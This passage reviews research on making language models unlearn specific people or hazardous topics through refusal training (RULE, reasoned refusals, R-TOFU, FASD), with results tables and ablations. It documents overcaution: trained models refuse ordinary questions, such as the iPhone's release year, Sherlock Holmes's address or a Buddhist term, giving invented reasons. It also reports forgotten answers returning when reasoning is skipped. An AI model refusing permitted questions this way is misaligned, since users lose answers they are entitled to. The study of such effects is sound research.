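The model first goes through ordinary refusal training on a small forget set, because reinforcement learning can't reward refusals if the model never refuses. This training also makes it refuse similar questions. Reinforcement learning then uses a mix of forget questions and boundary questions. GPT-4o-mini writes the boundary questions by replacing the person in a forget question with someone else, such as Stephen King with J. K. Rowling. They therefore resemble the same-pattern neighbors that lost the most in Chang and Lee's tests.

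The reward has two equally weighted parts for each kind of question:

| Response | Question about King | Question about Rowling |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal that names the person | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal that doesn't name the person | 0.5 | 0 |
| Answer that names the person and matches the original model's | 0.5 | 1 |
| Different answer that names the person | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If training uses both kinds of question equally often, a model that gives the same "I don't know" to everything averages 0.25, and one that refuses everything by name averages 0.5. A model that still answers everything and names the person each time averages 0.75, so refusing everything scores worse than not unlearning at all. Only a model that tells the two people apart can average 1. The point for naming the person also encourages the model to tie its refusal to the name.

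Two features weaken this incentive. The training penalises the model for drifting from its state after the refusal training, which helps preserve its refusals, including any unwanted ones. The program also recognises refusals by matching answers against a list of patterns, so an unusually worded refusal of a Rowling question could still earn 0.5.

The table gives ROUGE recall (times 100) on RWKU for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GRPO and Reinforce++ are two reinforcement learning algorithms.

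| Training | Forgotten person, questions | Forgotten person, fill in the blank | Neighbors, questions | Neighbors, fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 93.1 |
| Refusal training only | 43.0 | 77.1 | 71.6 | 83.2 |
| RULE with GRPO | 16.8 | 28.0 | 71.3 | 76.2 |
| RULE with Reinforce++ | 12.6 | 20.2 | 61.2 | 67.3 |
| Negative preference optimization with KL | 40.6 | 52.5 | 72.1 | 83.2 |

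Reinforcement learning with GRPO cut the score on questions about the forgotten person from 43.0 to 16.8 and barely changed the score on neighbor questions. Overall, the model lost 76% of its score on questions about the forgotten person and 13% on neighbor questions. In RWKU's own experiments, plain rejection tuning lowered these scores by 82% and 47%. The starting scores differ slightly between the two papers, but not enough to explain the gap on neighbor questions.

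The refusal also spread to fill-in-the-blank items, which plain refusal training had hardly affected. On those items the model lost 67% of its score for the forgotten person, but also 18% of its score for neighbors.

The GRPO model left less of the forgotten knowledge accessible than all nine versions of the baselines, but it also retained less neighboring knowledge. Its combined neighbor score was 73.7, compared with 75.1 to 81.4 for the baselines, which suppress answers instead of training refusals. Zhang, Jin and colleagues describe the result as the best available trade-off between forgetting and retention.

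Refusals show little sign of spreading beyond facts about people. The model's score on RWKU's factuality test rose from 53.7 to 54.8. The variety of wording in its open-ended replies rose from 705 to 712, whereas plain rejection tuning had lowered that variety.

### What the boundary questions contribute

Without the initial refusal training, the GRPO model kept a neighbor score of 85.2 but barely forgot anything. It scored 71.4 on the person it was meant to forget, compared with 76.9 before unlearning. Changing the boundary questions lowered the neighbor score to 23.6 and the model's score on that person to 19.9, below the full method's 27.7.

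That run replaced the boundary questions with another person's forget set rather than removing them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues call the replacements "unrelated rejection targets" in one place and information the model should retain in another, so it isn't clear whether the reward favoured refusing these questions or answering them. If it favoured refusing, the run had no examples that called for an answer, so a collapse is unsurprising.

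They describe the result as a collapse into universal refusal, but some of the model's output was probably garbled too. They rated responses about the forgotten person for fluency, helpfulness and truthfulness, and combined the ratings into one score. The model with refusal training alone scored 73.4, and the one with the replaced questions scored 25.4. A model that declined politely every time should have scored much higher than 25.4.

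### Giving a reason before the refusal

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, have the model write out a reason. For each forget example, DeepSeek-reasoner, a model that reasons at length before it answers, receives the name of the topic to unlearn and writes a reasoning trace, followed by a refusal that offers to discuss something else. The training loss is

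$$L = L_{\text{target}} + \alpha L_{\text{GA}}$$

Here $L_{\text{target}}$ is the ordinary loss on the trace and the refusal. $L_{\text{GA}}$ combines gradient ascent on the forget examples with a retain loss. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the retain loss contributes little to the total loss.

A reasoning trace could limit spread by delaying the choice between answering and refusing. In IDK fine-tuning, the first token largely determines that choice. A model that first writes about the question has more text specific to that question when it decides. Kim and Kim's experiment on harmful requests is consistent with this, since putting the refusal sentence after the explanation caused fewer false refusals than putting it first.

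Liao and colleagues had DeepSeek-reasoner score responses from 0 to 10. "Unlearning quality" averages relevance, rejection and helpfulness, and "retention quality" averages readability, specificity and logic. A fluent refusal can score high on readability, so specificity is the better guide to over-abstention. The table shows how removing parts of the method changed the results on hazardous biology questions from WMDP and on TOFU with 10 authors unlearned.

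| Training | WMDP unlearning | WMDP retention | WMDP specificity | TOFU unlearning | TOFU retention | TOFU specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.01 | 4.19 | 2.56 | 7.00 | 4.90 | 3.68 |
| No reasoning | 8.99 | 2.87 | 0.15 | 8.97 | 2.41 | 0.32 |
| No criteria for writing targets | 5.50 | 2.92 | 0.25 | 5.26 | 4.62 | 1.32 |
| No gradient-ascent and retain loss | 3.04 | 2.99 | 0.94 | 4.31 | 5.32 | 3.67 |

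Removing the reasoning raised unlearning quality by about 2 points on both benchmarks but brought specificity close to zero, because the model learned to refuse almost anything. When asked what the term "honji" means in Tendai Buddhism, it declined on the grounds that the user had shared sensitive information about pathogens, while the full model answered the question.

In this run, DeepSeek-reasoner wrote a separate refusal for each forget example, with an explanation and alternative topics, rather than a fixed template. Refusal still spread to facts the model should keep, so varied wording is not enough to prevent the spread.

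A reasoning trace is also not enough without clear instructions for writing it. When Liao and colleagues dropped the criteria that call for logical explanations and tell the model to withhold only the named topic, specificity on WMDP fell to 0.25, nearly as low as without reasoning. The loss that includes retained examples helped on WMDP but did not change specificity on TOFU.

The same model wrote the targets and graded the results, which could favour the method. Liao and colleagues regraded the results with another model, Qwen3-plus, and the scores changed by less than 0.6 points.

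### The wording of the scope

Reasoning reduced the spread but did not prevent it. The next table compares the method with IDK fine-tuning on TOFU. Specificity is measured on questions about world facts, where the original model scored 8.61. Rejection is measured on questions about real authors, where the original model scored zero.

| Authors removed | Specificity, IDK fine-tuning | Specificity, reasoned refusal | Rejection, IDK fine-tuning | Rejection, reasoned refusal |
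|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.91 | 4.23 | 0.05 | 5.65 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 3.68 | 1.24 | 6.64 |
| 20 | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 8.01 |

The reasoned refusal did more damage to world facts than IDK fine-tuning when two authors were removed, and about the same amount when 20 were removed. It did less damage only in the middle case, the one used for the removal tests.

Liao and colleagues say they measured unlearning quality, using rejection scores, on TOFU's questions about real authors, which TOFU uses to check what a model should still answer. If that description is accurate, a high unlearning score on TOFU is a sign of over-abstention, and the method scored high at every forget-set size.

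This may be because DeepSeek-reasoner was told that the topic to unlearn was "author profile", which describes real authors as well as invented ones. A category works as a scope for hazardous biology, where the request is to withhold a whole category, but a request to remove ten named people needs a list of names.

When Liao and colleagues widened the description to "personal information" in the two-author task, specificity fell from 4.23 to 2.31. The model refused to say when the first iPhone came out, reasoning that the release year "falls under personal information about a particular product's introduction". It also refused to give Sherlock Holmes's address and the year the *Titanic* sank. With the narrower description, it tried to answer all three questions.

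The model thus gave a reason for refusing whether or not a good one existed. Its training may have encouraged this, because the reasoning targets cover only forget examples and every trace ends in a refusal. Adding retained questions with traces that conclude the question is out of scope would give the model examples of both outcomes.

### Models that already reason

Some models write a reasoning trace before every answer, so unlearning has to deal with two texts. A model might refuse in its answer after stating the forgotten fact in its reasoning. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, adapted TOFU to test this. GPT-4o wrote a trace for each question about an invented author, modelled on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about a similar question on a real author. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the result and compared three refusal targets, all with the ordinary retain loss:

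- **Direct refusal** replaces both the trace and the answer with "I don't know".
- **Answer-only refusal** leaves the trace in place, excludes it from the loss and replaces the answer.
- **Reasoned refusal** replaces the trace with one that considers the question, becomes hesitant and ends in uncertainty.

Utility here combines scores on retained authors, real authors and world facts. The other two scores measure how much of the forgotten content has disappeared from the answers and from the traces.

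| Authors removed | Refusal target | Utility | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in traces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct | 0.695 | 0.343 | 0.407 | 0.482 |
| 2 | Answer-only | 0.679 | 0.918 | 0.082 | 0.560 |
| 2 | Reasoned | 0.604 | 0.675 | 0.535 | 0.605 |
| 10 | Direct | 0.687 | 0.277 | 0.300 | 0.421 |
| 10 | Answer-only | 0.645 | 0.772 | 0.004 | 0.474 |
| 10 | Reasoned | 0.608 | 0.504 | 0.317 | 0.476 |
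| 20 | Direct | 0.712 | 0.246 | 0.200 | 0.386 |
| 20 | Answer-only | 0.728 | 0.255 | 0.005 | 0.329 |
| 20 | Reasoned | 0.632 | 0.388 | 0.180 | 0.400 |

The reasoned refusal has the best average at every size, but none of its advantage comes from retained questions, because its utility is the lowest of the three in every case. It therefore contained spread less well than the simpler refusals. With two authors removed, it beats the answer-only refusal by 0.045. Better forgetting in the traces adds 0.151 to the average, while worse forgetting in the answers subtracts 0.081 and lower utility subtracts 0.025. Its lead over the direct refusal is 0.123, which comes from both kinds of forgetting and is reduced by 0.030 by lower utility.

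None of these models collapsed, unlike those in the standard TOFU experiments, often because they hadn't learned to refuse reliably. A model that refused every forget question would score close to 1 on forgetting in answers, but with 20 authors removed, none of the three scored above 0.39.

With 10 authors removed, answer-only refusal withheld most of the forgotten answers and kept a utility of 0.645, whereas IDK fine-tuning had brought Llama-2-7B-chat's utility to zero at that size. Utility may have stayed higher because the trace still stated the forgotten facts. The model had written several sentences about the particular author before it had to refuse, which would make forgotten and retained authors easy to tell apart. This is only a guess, since the models and training lengths also differed. It would also be an impractical way to keep refusal from spreading, because the trace reveals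 what the answer withholds.

Yoon and colleagues also found that making the model skip its reasoning or cut it short could bring back forgotten answers. After four passes of training on direct refusals, the model seemed to have forgotten everything when it reasoned normally, but it still gave many of the answers when it started from an empty reasoning trace. This suggests that its refusals depended at least partly on the reasoning format. Testing it with an empty trace on questions about facts it should keep could show whether false refusals disappear too.

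### Two teachers from one model

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* uses a frozen copy of the model to guide training. On forget questions, the copy is told that it doesn't recognise the person and should reply only that it doesn't know. On retained questions, its instructions contain the right answer. The model being trained doesn't see these instructions. It writes its own responses and learns to match the copy's next-token probabilities at each step.

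Two further parts of the training deal with the forgotten knowledge. One blocks the copy from passing on tokens of the forgotten answer, since the copy might otherwise complete an answer the student had already begun. The other is a separate loss that lowers the probability of the answer, as in negative preference optimization, but only on the words that contain the fact.

The researchers tested the method, FASD, on MLLMU-Bench, which contains photographs and biographies of 500 invented people. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B with 5% of the people removed. All figures are percentages, and accuracy is measured on multiple-choice questions.

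| Training | Accuracy, forgotten people | Accuracy, retained people | Refusals, retained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 59.8 | |
| Full method | 5.0 | 62.3 | 1.2 |
| No retained examples | 3.3 | 2.2 | 100 |
| No loss on the forgotten answer | 42.5 | 49.2 | 0.5 |
| No refusal teacher | 53.3 | 60.2 | 0.0 |

This is the most direct measurement of spread in this section because it counts refusals on retained questions. When trained without the retained examples, the model refused every retained question, even though its refusals came from its own copy and varied in wording. When trained with them, it refused about 1 in 86. A refusal rate is also useful because accuracy can fall for other reasons. In the run without the loss on the forgotten answer, accuracy on retained people fell by more than 10 points, but almost none of that drop came from refusals.

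The retained questions came from the same set as the training examples, so a low refusal rate on them is easier to get. The benchmark's questions about real celebrities are a better check because training didn't use them. ROUGE on those questions was 0.427 before unlearning and 0.437 after, and it stayed at about 0.42 when the forget set grew to 10% and 15%. Widespread refusal would have lowered these scores. However, the test prompts included a worked example, which may encourage the model to answer.

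The researchers credit the 1:4 ratio of forget to retained examples with preventing a general bias towards refusal. Each pass uses 381 forget and 1,524 retained examples, but the student writes eight responses to each forget question and one to each retained question, so it writes twice as many responses to forget questions as to retained ones. The researchers kept the ratio fixed, so the experiment shows that the model needed retained examples but not how many it needed.

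The model may also refuse too narrowly. In the benchmark's second test on the forgotten people, which uses reworded questions and altered photographs, ROUGE fell only from 0.354 to 0.329, compared with a fall from 0.613 to 0.080 on the original questions. The altered photographs are the likelier cause, because ROUGE was 0.063 in a separate test that only reworded the questions. A model that refuses only when it sees a familiar photograph will rarely refuse questions about other people, but it also won't protect the person who asked for removal.

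### Reasoning, reward or extra data

The four papers use different models and scores, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. A neighbor score of 73.7 in RULE is ROUGE recall, a retention quality of 4.90 is a rating by another model, and a utility of 0.60 in R-TOFU is a harmonic mean. The effect of removing a component can still be compared within each study. Removing the retained examples from FASD sharply reduced retention, as did removing the proper boundary questions from RULE. In Liao and colleagues' method, removing only the reasoning lowered retention quality by about a third on WMDP and by half on TOFU. Removing the whole reasoned target, which left gradient ascent and a retain loss, lowered it to zero on both.

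The reward's effect is the hardest to separate from the effect of the data. Chang and Lee trained on similar questions with an ordinary loss, and IDK fine-tuning still lost two-thirds of its score on them. RULE's score on neighbors dropped much less, which suggests that the reward helps. But RULE starts with a light round of refusal training, and RWKU targets one person at a time, whereas Chang and Lee removed ten people together. JensUn++ also kept its score drops small with questions in the same form as the forget set, and it used neither a reward nor a reasoning trace. Fine-tuning the RULE model on its boundary questions with an ordinary loss would separate the two explanations, but the main experiments don't include that run.

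Two studies tested the effect of reasoning more cleanly, by removing it, but only one found that reasoning protected other answers. In R-TOFU, reasoning improved forgetting but lowered utility.

The amount of training could also account for part of the gains. Over five passes, FASD trained on 7,620 retained examples and made 9,525 weight updates, and the student wrote about 15,000 responses to forget questions. IDK fine-tuning on ten TOFU authors used at most 1,000 retained examples and about 31 updates of 32 forget questions each. RULE, by contrast, used about 12% as much forget text and 8% as much retained text as its baselines, though it needed several sampled responses to each boundary question and a second model to write those questions.
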